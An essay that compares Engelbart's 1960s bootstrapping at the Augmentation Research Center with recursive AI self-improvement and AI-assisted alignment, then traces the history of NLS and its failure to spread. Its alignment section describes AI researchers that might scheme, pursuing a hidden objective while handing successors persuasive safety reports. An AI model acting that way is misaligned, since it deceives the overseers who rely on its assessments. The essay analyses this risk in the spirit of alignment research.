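# Engelbart's bootstrapping as a precedent for AI self-improvement and AI-assisted alignment

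## What was Engelbart's bootstrapping plan, and which AI plans resemble it?

Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) was an American engineer who ran a computing laboratory, the Augmentation Research Center (ARC), at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in the 1960s and 1970s. ARC built an early interactive computer system called NLS (oN-Line System), on which its members wrote, linked and organised their shared documents. Engelbart is best known for the computer mouse and a public demonstration of NLS in 1968, but according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his ideas, he thought more highly of the strategy behind the work. In this strategy, which he called bootstrapping, a team uses the tools it builds to build better tools, so that each improvement helps with the next.

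Bootstrapping is one case of an improvement loop, a process whose output makes the next round of the same process faster or better. Two well-known arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) rely on similar loops. The first, recursive self-improvement, holds that AI systems able to do AI research will produce more capable AI systems, which will do the research better still. The second is AI-assisted alignment. Its proponents hope that AI systems can do part or all of the research needed to align later AI systems, which means making them pursue what their developers and users intend. Engelbart's is the only one of the three loops that has already ended.

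### The 1962 report

The plan came before the laboratory. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, proposed a programme to make people better at handling complex problems, and he had diplomats and attorneys in mind as much as scientists. His starting claim was that a person's intellectual effectiveness probably does not run up against the limits of intelligence. It depends heavily on four things that a culture supplies, which he called augmentation means:

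- artifacts, the physical objects with which people handle materials and symbols
- language, by which he meant the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols for those concepts
- methodology, the procedures and strategies a person uses to solve problems
- training, which brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they are of practical use.

Augmentation here means increasing what people can do by developing all of these together, rather than replacing the people. Engelbart treated the trained person and the four means as one system, and he wanted to redesign it as an engineer would. One of his illustrations shows the opposite effect, giving the results of tying a brick to a pencil to "de-augment" the writer.

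To explain why the parts had to change together, Engelbart imagined a new writing machine. It differs from a fast electric typewriter only in that the user can sweep a pencil-like reader over a line of old text and have the machine type that line again. A writer who can copy this easily can assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones, so the first draft can be written in any order. Once reordering is easy, it becomes worthwhile to keep special files that feed the current work, and those files let the writer manage more complicated procedures. New possibilities at the higher levels then make it worth changing things lower down. Engelbart thought that working through all these consequences would occupy a person for a long time. He expected the market to get there slowly, because equipment and habits would each change a little at a time, and thought a research group that looked for the whole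 chain of changes would be considerably faster. On this account, much of the gain comes after the machine is introduced, as people rework their methods and learn the new ones.

Engelbart chose computer programming as the task to improve. Most of his nine reasons were practical. A programmer can work alone on large and realistic problems. Programs have an unambiguous form, so even a computer of 1962 could do something useful with them. Programmers already had access to computers and were used to formal methods. Programs can also be tested rigorously by asking "Does it actually work?", and few other complex designs can be tested so easily. The strategy depends on the ninth reason, which is that research on augmentation itself required a great deal of programming, so better-equipped programmers would speed up the research that had equipped them.

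Under the heading "Basic regenerative feature", Engelbart based this point on two facts. The researchers were developing ways to make people more effective at complex intellectual problems, and they had such problems themselves. "They are developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong," he wrote. He advised turning loose one or more groups of four to six people and telling them to get good at whatever programming their own research demanded, starting with simple operations on text and symbols and working upwards. He wanted the early results to be quick and rough, like scaffolding, partly because ideas that seemed essential at the start might look obsolete later, and partly because rough improvements could already help the researchers make harder ones.

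Engelbart deliberately left measurement loose in the plan. He had previously recommended controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful record-keeping from the outset. By 1962 he had dropped most of this, in part because he had come to appreciate how much regeneration might offer. He still required the group to know when an improvement had occurred and to be able to rank two competing innovations, and he suggested that a small unit within the group assess its progress. He expected progress to be obvious from how quickly members could build a program or find the flaws in someone else's. They should bring more science into the work only if no gains were obvious "after a year or so". That seems reasonable for a small team in a hurry, but it means that the people who made the tools also judged them, which limits how much an outsider can learn from their verdict.

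Engelbart planned to divide the work once the first group had shown gains. One group would go on making tools for the researchers, "lifting itself by the bootstraps up the scale of intellectual capability". Another would turn the results into systems for outside users, starting with programmers, and would supply a general kit that included tools for making further tools. He wrote that getting people to accept the new techniques and apply them to important problems might by then be "the most critical problem of all", and NLS did eventually fail to spread. The strategy had its name by the 1968 demonstration. One of the slides, reproduced by the Doug Engelbart Institute, defines bootstrapping by the rule that the experimental system is for the "real-life use" of the team developing it.

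The two facts behind the regenerative feature establish that the output of the research can go back in as input, but not how much each round adds to the next. Engelbart was hopeful about this. He saw no particular reason why gains in intellectual effectiveness should not be comparable to the gains in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships, and he expected improvement to continue until every contributing discipline had come to a standstill. But he presented all this as a hypothesis, and he asked first for a test of it and a "calibration on the gains if any".

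### Machines that design machines

Three years later the British statistician I. J. Good, whose 1958 paper Engelbart had cited, described a loop in which machines take over the designing. Engelbart had insisted that nobody needed to wait for more intelligent computers before starting, whereas Good's loop can't begin until someone builds one.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

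It is hard to dispute Good's first step, that a machine better at design than its designers should be able to improve on their work. An explosion also requires that the improvements do not shrink from one round to the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observed that many people had come to question Good's "unquestionably", and he recast the dispute as one about a quantity, k. He borrowed the symbol from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. In an improvement loop, k is a feedback factor that measures how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces in the next round. If k is below one, each round adds less than the one before and the process dies out. If k is slightly above one, the result is steady compound growth,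 like the world economy's over recent decades. Good's explosion needs a k well above one and short rounds. Neither his definition nor his syllogism establishes the value of k, and Engelbart left the same quantity open for the human loop when he wrote "gains if any".

Good also said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote him usually leave out that condition, according to a Gizmodo article about him, and Yudkowsky's quotation stops just before it. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If nobody can foresee those principles, the first machine's docility is weak evidence that later ones will be docile.

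### An AI researcher to align its successors

In 2022, more than half a century later, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed a loop meant to deal with that difficulty. He suggested that the field aim for a minimal viable product, the simplest version of something that does a useful job. Here, that meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. He reasoned that people might never solve the whole problem unaided, but might not have to. Judging an idea is often easier than having it, so people could choose the best of a hundred or a million proposals generated by AI. Skilled researchers were scarce, and automation would let an organisation make progress by using more computing power. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts. Nor would it have to be perfectly aligned, since useful alignment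 research does not require access to the open internet or the wider world.

Leike acknowledged a serious drawback. Alignment research involves much of the same daily work as other machine-learning research, so if a system could speed up alignment, similar systems would speed up AI development in general, possibly by more. He answered that other developers would probably automate machine-learning research anyway, in which case work on the alignment version would not change the overall pace much. The case for the plan therefore depends partly on a forecast of what those developers would do.

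OpenAI made the idea into a programme the following year. In July 2023, with OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company launched a team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then. The alignment methods of the time relied on people to supervise AI systems, and people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's goal was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI agent that can propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human help. With enough computing power it would then "iteratively align superintelligence". Aligning the first such researcher was to take three kinds of work:

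1. Developing a training method that scales. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to judge alone, and the team would study how training carries over to tasks that nobody can supervise.
2. Validating the result, with automated searches for problematic behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Stress-testing the whole procedure by training some models to be misaligned on purpose and confirming that the checks catch them.

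The company gave itself four years. Success was to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine-learning and safety community that the problem had been solved. Engelbart's test was very different, because a programmer could apply it by running the program. Later that month, Leike discussed the plan on the podcast AXRP. The notes for the episode, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), describe the plan as building a "trustworthy" human-level alignment researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. Engelbart did not need to describe his tools as trustworthy. Developers, including Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, have since built and tested automated alignment researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how agents powered by Claude were set to work on ten kinds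 of misbehaviour.

Most of the difficulty lies in the iteration. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches what it would involve for a series of AI agents, starting with Agent 0. At each stage, people work with many copies of Agent N on alignment techniques for Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. People delegate more of the work at every stage. The scheme requires that Agent 0 is not scheming, and that each agent is close enough in capability to its successor to handle the research that successor requires. Bowkis and colleagues write that the plan "bootstraps" its way upwards. They use the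 word more loosely than Engelbart did, since each round has to produce an assessment of the next agent as well as the agent itself.

### The three loops compared

The table compares the plans as their proponents first described them. The alignment column is based on the sketch by Bowkis and colleagues.

| | Engelbart's bootstrapping | Recursive self-improvement | AI-assisted alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
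| What improves | People's ability to handle complex intellectual problems | The capability of AI systems, including their skill at designing AI systems | How reliably AI systems pursue what people intend, and the methods for checking this |
| Who does the improving | A small team of people, who are also the first users | AI systems, once one of them surpasses people at design | AI researchers and people together, with the people delegating more each round |
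| What goes back into the next round | Tools, methods and skills that the team takes into its own work | A more capable AI system, which does the next round of design | A more capable researcher, with evidence that people can rely on it |
| What people must still do | Choose the problems, write the programs and learn the new ways of working | Build the first machine and keep it under control | Align the first researcher, set the direction and decide whether the evidence justifies each handover |
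| How anyone would recognise success | The team does its own work visibly faster, within a year or so | Each system outperforms its predecessor, above all at design | Specialists find the evidence convincing, without being able to observe the property itself directly |

The last row matters most for comparing the plans. Engelbart's loop could continue as long as each round left the team more capable. He could accept temporary tools because people soon notice a bad text editor and can drop it, while a clumsy but useful one still speeds up work on its replacement. An editor also has no aims of its own, and using a better one doesn't change a programmer's goals, so nobody had to check after every round whether the improved worker still shared the laboratory's goals.

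The AI capability loop is similar in this one respect. If an AI system designs a successor that is worse at research, the developers can see this in their measurements, discard the successor and try again. The loop could run for many rounds on ability alone, although the people who have to live with the resulting systems need much more from them, as Good acknowledges in his proviso.

In the alignment loop, each researcher has to pass on trustworthiness as well as ability, and ability does not guarantee trustworthiness. An able researcher with a hidden objective could produce an able successor that shares the objective, together with a persuasive report that the successor is safe. Even an honest researcher could misjudge whether its successor is safe. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capability researchers mostly aim for properties that are easy to measure, so they can train a model, test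 it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model would take misaligned actions, and they cannot safely find out by deploying it. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results imply. If they judge wrongly, they may deploy an untrustworthy agent, which then helps to assess the next one.

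Such errors could accumulate. Suppose the first researcher is trustworthy, and every trustworthy researcher has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor. The chance that the next ten researchers are all trustworthy is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. The 95% is invented, and the calculation assumes it stays constant. It could rise if trustworthy researchers get better at finding faults that their makers missed, which is roughly what supporters of the plan hope for. It could also fall, since more capable agents produce work that is harder to evaluate. Developers can see when ability has slipped and repeat the round, but they might not notice a loss of trustworthiness. Bowkis and colleagues add a requirement that the other two loops lack. If the next agent will do alignment research, its assessors must estimate both whether it is scheming and whether people will be able to assess its research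 well enough to judge the agent after it.

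## What did Engelbart's laboratory gain from using its own tools?

Engelbart got his project funded in 1963, and over the next five years his staff built the kind of system his 1962 report had called for and began moving their own work onto it. They believed, for some good reasons, that it made them faster. They described the tools in detail, but their main accounts give no figure for the improvement, so the evidence that bootstrapping worked is mostly their testimony.

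### How the staff built NLS with NLS

*A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes the laboratory when a shared computer with twelve display consoles was just coming into service. Ten of the consoles were normally in staff offices. The staff were meant to do all their work on the system, including specifications, programs, memos, plans and scratch notes.

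NLS organized text as an outline of numbered statements, each typically a paragraph of prose or a line of a program. A user could choose to see only the top levels of the outline, the first line of each statement, or the statements containing certain words. The same features therefore helped people draft reports and understand their colleagues' programs.

The command for deleting a word illustrates how the team rebuilt its own system. The user typed D and then W, pointed at the word with the mouse and pressed a key to confirm, and the display gave feedback along the way. At first the designers drew exchanges like this as charts, with a box for each state and a line for each possible action. The charts served them well, but covered only the exchange between user and computer. The designers wanted a notation that also covered the operations themselves, that they could write and revise with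 their own text tools, and that a program could translate into a working system. They called the result Control Metalanguage. Three translating programs took them from written text to a running NLS:

1. Tree Meta was a compiler-compiler. A compiler translates a programming language into instructions that a machine can run, and a compiler-compiler generates compilers from descriptions of languages. The team described Control Metalanguage in Tree Meta's notation and got a translator for it.
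2. The Control Metalanguage translator took the team's description of the user's commands and produced the control processor, the part of NLS that responded to keystrokes and mouse movements.
3. The compiler for MOL (Machine-Oriented Language) handled the routines that did the underlying work, such as removing text from a file or building a display.

A programmer who disliked a step in the Delete Word command could find its description with NLS, edit it there, compile it from the same console and use the new version for the next job. This turn of Engelbart's loop could be short because, according to Engelbart and English, changing an existing command often required only an edit to its description. A new function took more work, because someone might have to write new MOL routines, add terms to the metalanguage and regenerate its translator. They wrote that working on line would "greatly reduce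 the effort", but gave no figures. Some of the benefits were still predictions in 1968. For example, they hoped the command descriptions would also serve as completely accurate user documentation.

The programming tools continued to improve. *Working Together* (Engelbart and Lehtman, 1988) describes a program librarian that ran at night, recompiled any file of code that had changed and, if it found no errors, assembled a new version of the system. It also kept a catalogue of procedures, so programmers could jump from a reference to an unfamiliar procedure straight to its text. They could swap in their own version of a procedure to try it out, and set a stopping point for debugging by pointing at a name on the screen. Some extensions that users wrote for themselves became part of everyone's tools. *A Lifetime Pursuit*, Christina Engelbart's history of her father's work, adds that the staff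 linked source code to design documents, bug reports and change requests. She attributes much of the laboratory's unusually creative output to everyone there working this way. She was also his long-time business partner, and she doesn't compare the laboratory with a team that worked differently.

### The demonstration and the Journal

Engelbart demonstrated NLS on 9 December 1968 at a computer conference in San Francisco, before an audience that the Computer History Museum puts at over 1,000. *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, his later history of the work, describes him sitting at a console on the stage while a projector put his display on a 20-foot screen. Two leased microwave links carried pictures from the laboratory, roughly 30 miles away, and about 17 people helped. The agenda for the talk was an NLS file. Engelbart typed a shopping list and sorted it into categories. A colleague at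 the laboratory moved a cursor on the projected screen, another explained the software by navigating through its code, and a third appeared in a window while he and Engelbart took turns controlling the shared display.

The session lasted 90 minutes. Charles Irby, an engineer in the audience, went looking for Bill English afterwards and talked his way into a job. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) quotes Irby's recollection that people were "spellbound".

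Engelbart writes that the team added no special features to NLS for the demonstration. If so, the audience saw a tool that its makers used every day, and how fluently a practised person could work with it. This is good evidence that NLS did what its designers claimed, but much weaker evidence about the bootstrapping loop, since the audience could not tell how long NLS had taken to build or how long it would have taken with ordinary tools.

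The Journal, which came into regular use in 1970 and 1971, extended the loop from programming to the laboratory's discussions. It was a permanent archive combined with electronic mail. When a member submitted a message or document, the system gave it a catalogue number and stored it so that nobody could alter it. Later documents could link to any passage in it. Around the same time, the staff began keeping cost records, work forecasts and purchase requests in NLS.

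Engelbart originally planned to let people choose whether to record a message in the Journal, but decided against it because he expected them to record far less than would later prove useful. He recalled that one person never managed to enter a memo because the thought that it was "forever" stopped him. Another, a valuable contributor, objected so strongly that the policy may have hastened his departure. After a year or so, nearly everyone used the Journal routinely.

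Bardini and Friedewald count more than 30,000 Journal entries in five years. That is around three a week per person for a staff of 40. People used the Journal, but they had no other choice, so the count is a poor measure of whether it helped them. Bardini and Friedewald conclude that it became a powerful way to pass on information quickly and discuss half-formed ideas. They are less sure that it ever became the planning tool its creators intended.

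### Did the gains compound?

If NLS did make its programmers faster, that could still have been a one-time gain, like the gain from replacing a typewriter with a word processor.

The move to a new computer, a PDP-10, around 1970 is the best candidate for a gain that fed into the next round. ARC's programmers used the old version of NLS to write the new one. With Tree Meta, they made a compiler that ran on their existing computer but produced code for the PDP-10. They sent that code over the ARPANET, the US Defense Department's experimental computer network, to be tested on a machine at the University of Utah that could run it. They did all this from the same consoles, and Engelbart says the job took a "remarkably short time". Tools from one round clearly contributed to the next, and Tree Meta did so repeatedly. Engelbart and Lehtman report that the team used it to get onto four types of machine.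 But Engelbart does not say how many weeks the move took or how long he would have expected it to take otherwise, and he gives the network part of the credit.

Even if the staff did get faster over the years, other changes would have had the same effect. In 1963 they worked on a small computer that read its programs from paper tape, and after a crash someone had to reload the program and the latest copy of the working file. The 1968 machine had about sixteen times as much memory and a large disk. The staff also grew. Engelbart remembered about 18 people in 1969 and about 45 in 1976, but Bardini and Friedewald put the 1969 team at about 30, so even a rough output per person would be hard to calculate. We therefore can't tell from a long list of inventions how much was due to bootstrapping and how much to better machines and more people.

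There is also some evidence that the team did not always replace its quick, rough tools, although the 1962 plan called for this. Bardini and Friedewald quote the minutes of a February 1972 staff meeting at which members complained about "hurried, short-term, make-shift efforts" that the laboratory had left in place without redesigning. The Journal was one example. If this was common, the team had to build later work on rough tools, and working around their faults would have reduced the expected gain.

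The laboratory chose its pointing device by careful measurement. It timed people selecting items on a screen with several devices and counted the time they lost to errors, and the mouse performed best. Engelbart and English reasonably caution that the result applied to their own style of working. They report no similar test of how fast the team could write a program or fix a fault.

In a 1979 study, Teresa Roberts, who was outside the laboratory, compared NLS with three other text editors, TECO, Wylbur and Wang. *Experimental Evaluation of the ZOG Frame Editor* (Robertson, McCracken and Newell, 1981) describes her speed test. Expert users made 53 marked corrections in a set of short documents, then went back to fix anything they had missed or got wrong. They also took a typing test so that she could allow for differences in typing speed. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues report that TECO and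 Wylbur were significantly slower to use than NLS and Wang. This is independent evidence that experts could do basic editing quickly with NLS. But the study compared finished editors, so it gives little evidence about whether having NLS helped the laboratory improve it faster.

Robertson and colleagues came closer to measuring one round of bootstrapping. They ran Roberts's tasks on an editor their own group had built and found it about as slow as TECO, the slowest of the four editors she had tested. They broke the time down into keystrokes, pauses and delays, and worked out which changes would speed up editing. A team that made such changes, repeated the test and recorded how long each revision took would learn how much it had gained in each round. Engelbart's group had no comparable measurements, and SRI had already sold NLS by the time Roberts finished her study.

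Without such figures, it is uncertain whether the laboratory's gains compounded or the loop failed. ARC lost its funding and many of its staff in the 1970s, but a team can lose support while it is still getting faster. ARC members' testimony makes it likely that the tools helped them, and the PDP-10 move makes it plausible that one round of improvements helped the next, but neither is enough to estimate the feedback factor.

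### What the tools cost to learn

The time people spent learning must be subtracted from whatever they gained. Barnes (1997), in *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, explains that Engelbart thought people learn in small steps, each depending on earlier ones, rather than in large leaps.

The best-known example is the keyset, a device with five keys that the user pressed singly or together, like chords on a piano. The keys gave 31 combinations, and the letters followed the binary numbers from 1 to 26, so A was one key, B was another and C was both at once. Typing on it was slower than two-handed typing on a normal keyboard, but the user could give commands with one hand while pointing with the mouse in the other. People tended to switch to the keyboard for anything longer than about ten characters.

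Engelbart and English estimated, from experience and an experiment, that about five hours of practice made the keyset worth using. Engelbart says his six-year-old children learned the code in less than a week. SRI once used the keyset to test whether computer-aided training helped people learn physical skills, but everyone learned it so fast that the researchers could not tell the computer-aided group from the other. Engelbart and Lehtman write that most members of the laboratory became proficient.

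The rest of the system probably took longer to learn, though the documented training times are for the keyset. The 1968 paper lists only five operations, such as delete and move, and nine kinds of thing to apply them to, which would give up to 45 commands from 14 terms. But some of the nine were unfamiliar, such as the "plex", a complete list of branches in the outline. Users also had to learn the codes that controlled what they saw. A skilled person might change the view several times in as many seconds, which presumably took a lot of practice. Engelbart and English found that people generally disliked the numbered outlines at first and later came to prefer them to ordinary text.

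Engelbart thought the effort of learning was well worth it. When people told him a system had to be easy to learn and natural to use, he thought of a tricycle, which anyone can ride at once. He asked how much it was worth to go further and faster after a few hours of learning to balance on a bicycle. He pointed out that people put far more effort into learning to drive than they were willing to put into learning a computer system. In his view, what seems natural is only "what we have grown to accept".

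The usual reply is that many people would never use such a system enough to benefit. Engelbart came to accept part of this objection. He and Lehtman wrote that newcomers need to be able to do a few simple things with very little learning, and that even experts are novices in the parts of a system they rarely use. They still wanted the system to reward people who learned more of it. Unlike ARC's staff, most of the outside users who complained about NLS's steep learning curve did not spend their whole working day in it.

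Suppose, for illustration, that a tool takes 40 hours to learn and then saves a full-time user 4 hours a week. That user breaks even after 10 weeks. Someone who uses the tool a tenth as much saves 0.4 hours a week and needs 100 weeks to break even. The tricycle argument can therefore be right for the full-time user and wrong for the lighter user.

A team that keeps improving its tools can replace them before users recover the time they spent learning them. If the laboratory replaces the tool after 8 weeks, the full-time user has spent 40 hours learning it and saved only 32. If a tool takes L hours to learn, saves s hours a week and lasts T weeks, the average gain is s − L/T hours a week. With the numbers above, a tool that lasts 20 weeks gains its user 2 hours a week. If the team produces replacements twice as fast, so that each tool lasts only 10 weeks, the gain is zero. Faster replacement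 can therefore cancel the gain from better tools, and a successful bootstrapping team is especially exposed to this because it is trying to replace its tools quickly.

Engelbart and Lehtman write that bootstrapping at ARC "caused us to constantly undercut our world", because the laboratory replaced its platforms just as people were getting used to them. Sometimes the replacement was worse for the staff, as when the laboratory gave up its fast local displays in the 1970s for the slower remote service that its outside customers had. It did this on the principle that it should work under the same conditions as they did.

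The invented example is probably too pessimistic about ARC. The laboratory kept its main computers for years rather than weeks, although smaller changes would have come more often. In the example, users also start from nothing with each new tool, and no tool saves more time than the last. The mouse and keyset survived several changes of equipment, so people kept at least those skills. If a second tool saved 8 hours a week instead of 4, its user would be 24 hours ahead after another 8 weeks, even after spending 40 hours learning it. Replacing tools quickly is worthwhile when each new tool is a large enough improvement, or when people can carry over enough of their existing skills.

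## Why did Engelbart's system fail to spread?

In 1962, Engelbart planned for the laboratory to take its tools to outside users once its own staff had gained from them. He tried this in the early 1970s, and it went badly. The Journal preserved many of the staff's memos about the trouble. Bardini and Friedewald quote them at length, so much of the evidence comes from people who did not yet know the outcome.

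### A library for the ARPANET

In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran the computing office of the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), told Engelbart that he wanted to connect the computers at the laboratories ARPA funded. According to Bardini and Friedewald, Engelbart remembered wondering why anyone would want to do that, but he soon saw how a network would suit his plans. The Doug Engelbart Institute mentions his enthusiasm but not his initial doubt. At a meeting of ARPA's contractors in April 1967, Engelbart volunteered to set up the Network Information Center (NIC) in his laboratory, and his staff were not pleased when he told them.

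The NIC's job was to collect documents about the network, including its protocols (the rules by which the computers exchanged data), send out paper copies and answer questions by telephone. Engelbart also wanted to use it to bring the network's users into the bootstrapping loop. They seemed the natural next group because they were computer professionals like his own staff, though with more varied skills. People who came to the NIC for documents might go on to write and discuss their own in NLS. In 1970 he wrote that the laboratory expected to offer its "Dialogue support system" to people around the country who wanted to work together on network business.

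Few of those people had asked for it. ARPA gave Engelbart no specific guidelines. When he asked the other laboratories what they wanted, some saw little need for the NIC, while others wanted it to take the lead in developing conventions for the whole network. He decided to provide a basic library and to offer NLS over the network, first for typewriter-like terminals and later for displays. When the NIC went online in late 1971, most of the network community still thought of it as a library.

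Electronic mail might have drawn more people to NLS. Everyone who used NLS mail logged in to the same computer, so the system could store a document once and send each recipient its location. Engelbart saw no need for a program that carried messages between computers. Other people on the network soon had several simpler mail programs. These were much less powerful, but NLS mail never caught on. Engelbart reported that customer groups could set up their own journals, so Bardini and Friedewald's claim that the mail and Journal features never had any exposure outside the laboratory is too strong for the later years.

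Many people who tried NLS over the network found it hard to learn, according to the Computer History Museum. It also strained the slow connections of the time. Many users turned to cruder but faster tools to get the NIC's information. Because those tools were also simpler, their popularity does not show whether users were put off more by NLS's difficulty or its slowness.

### What Watson's memos describe

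Richard Watson worked at ARC and by 1973 was in charge of its software development. In a January 1972 memo that Bardini and Friedewald quote, he recalled going to a meeting of the group that designed the network's protocols and finding that "ARC and NIC were somewhat of a joke". For months afterwards, people he knew kept asking why he had gone to work there, and he told them to wait and see. The NIC had only just gone online when he wrote the memo, so the meeting probably took place before most of these people could have used its online service.

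Watson gave a fuller explanation in October 1973. ARPA had given little or no guidance on which needs the NIC should meet, or at what cost. It had no procedure for telling the NIC when a new site joined the network, which the NIC needed to know for its databases. Two or three other groups were providing similar services. But Watson also blamed the laboratory's managers, himself included, for valuing the NIC mainly for what it could contribute to ARC's broader goals. He wrote that the NIC had to use NLS technology and "often has had to perceive these needs in NLS terms". As a result, it had misjudged some needs and failed to meet them.

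Suppose, for example, that an engineer in Utah wants a copy of a protocol document. A librarian would look for the fastest way to deliver it, but someone who believes everybody will eventually work in NLS may conclude the engineer needs a lesson in NLS. The lesson might help the engineer in the long run, but it is not what the engineer asked for.

Watson also thought it was hard to do research and provide a service on the same system. NLS had not been designed for many of the NIC's functions and lacked details that the NIC needed. The researchers kept changing it, and new problems altered the staff's priorities from day to day. Frequent change was the purpose of bootstrapping inside the laboratory, but it was disruptive for an outside user who looked something up once a week and had not chosen to take part.

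Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the NIC, replied the same day, arguing that information retrieval and resource sharing over a network deserved research in their own right. She asked the laboratory to stop treating the NIC as a "foster child" and wrote that her colleagues regarded its staff as "a nuisance" or "system hogs". Feinler had an interest in raising her group's standing. Watson had less to gain from criticising decisions he had supported, which makes his account more credible. If both were right, the staff who dealt most with outside users had too little influence over the system they offered those users.

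Engelbart did act on the need for stability. In 1974 the laboratory opened a separate subscription service, the Workshop Utility, on a computer that Tymshare, a commercial time-sharing company, ran under contract. Most of the clients were government organisations, and ARC gave them trainers and consultants. Engelbart defended this step, which was unusual for a research institute, in *Toward Integrated, Evolutionary Office Automation Systems* (1978). He thought the hardest remaining problems were in how people and organisations learn to use such tools, and that he could study these problems only with people who did their everyday work on a reliable system.

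The service found some committed users. The Doug Engelbart Institute writes that outside organisations used the system from 1974 into the late 1980s. Engelbart quotes an IBM evaluation for the Air Force, which concluded that NLS could help improve programmers' productivity. But some features were difficult to sell. Customers who wanted the laboratory's new graphics had to buy a terminal for $10,000 to $15,000, and Engelbart found that people would not pay for something they had never had and did not know they needed.

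### Trouble inside the laboratory

The laboratory kept growing, but it was losing some of its most experienced people while it tried to reach these users. In 1970 Xerox founded the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) nearby. Bill English, who had made the 1968 demonstration work, and Jeff Rulifson, another builder of NLS, were among those who left for PARC in 1970 and 1971. Bardini and Friedewald report that ARC's technical contribution to the ARPANET dropped sharply in 1972. It recovered only around 1974, thanks to two newcomers.

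In January 1972 Engelbart began an experiment on the human side of his work. He divided the whole staff into four discussion groups, called PODs, each mixed by age, sex, profession and length of service. Everyone had to attend at least two hours a week. That spring he launched two more activities, one to set the laboratory's goals and the other to work towards them.

Members of the PODs talked about raising children, philosophies of life and what hippies were really like. They also complained that the laboratory lacked clear roles, structure and goals, and that it was turning into a service operation. Notes from one meeting record an impression that Engelbart "goes off in a corner and hatches ideas" and then surprises everyone with them. The groups were supposed to evaluate the experiment after three months, but they could not agree on whether it had worked. In July Walter Bass, chair of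 the committee in charge, wrote, "Frankly we don't know what the hell is going on."

Some of the staff called in outside consultants. One of them, Gus Matzorkis, found a "largely unacknowledged clash of personal values systems". He also observed that people's relationships with Engelbart set the tone of the laboratory, and that Engelbart dominated it more than leaders do in most workplaces. His report went into the Journal in September 1972, and nobody submitted anything about the PODs after that.

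The complaints continued in November 1973, when Donald Wallace, a staff member, wrote a memo called "Of Mice and Man" that cast the staff as laboratory animals. He suggested that Engelbart was using fuzzy goals and apparently inept management to keep them in a state of "creative frustration", because this would maximise the chance of a breakthrough in programming. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. Bardini and Friedewald see the memo partly as a renewal of faith in the laboratory's purpose, since Wallace still thought the breakthrough was worth having. Even if he was joking, the memo suggests that the goals were no clearer to him than they had been to the PODs the year before.

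All of this rests on memos, meeting notes and the consultant's report, but the evidence is thinner for what happened after some of the staff discovered Erhard Seminars Training (EST), an intensive and often harsh self-improvement course. The Journal shows that one POD began to evaluate EST in May 1972 and that Bass recommended it. Bardini and Friedewald add that Engelbart offered to pay half the cost for anyone who wanted to go. For the rest, they draw on a 1982 book by the computer scientist Jacques Vallée, who called his account "composite, imaginary, fictionalized".

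In Vallée's version, people who have taken the EST course press the laboratory's managers to take it, and then everyone else, until a few essential members of the team refuse. Bardini and Friedewald interpret the story with René Girard's theory of scapegoats and conclude that Engelbart became the final victim. Vallée stood by his account in a 1996 interview, and other former members vividly remembered the episode, so EST probably did divide the staff. But the sequence of events comes from a fictionalised text, and the scapegoating is the historians' interpretation of that text. The course also arrived months after Watson had reported that people on the network thought of the NIC as a joke, so it cannot have caused that reputation.

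### How the funding ended

Bardini and Friedewald write that ARPA stopped funding the laboratory in 1974, but Engelbart gives later dates. In 1978 he wrote of twelve years of continuous ARPA funding from 1963, which would mean it lasted until about 1975. Engelbart (1986) says significant support from ARPA and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center ended in 1977, but adds that from 1974 the money increasingly went to projects that other organisations had specified, and that his own line of research "virtually stopped". Most likely, ARPA stopped supporting Engelbart's programme in 1974 but kept paying the laboratory for other work for another year or more.

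ARPA had several possible reasons for cutting its support. The Computer History Museum points out that Taylor left the agency in 1969 and that ARPA changed its funding policy as the government cut back. Course notes from the University of British Columbia suggest that ARPA had come to see Engelbart's idea of putting the network at the centre of all work as unrealistic. They also suggest that time-sharing, in which many people used one computer at once, was going out of fashion as a research topic. On that account, the laboratory suffered from changing research fashions as well as from its record with users.

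The laboratory also fitted poorly into SRI. Engelbart compared the rest of the institute to a farmers' market because small groups of researchers found their own projects and regrouped when those ended. His laboratory had a single long-term goal and a large system to maintain. In the autumn of 1976, SRI replaced him as director. He recalled in the Smithsonian Institution's *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (1994) that his staff started leaving for PARC within weeks and about fourteen of them ended up there.

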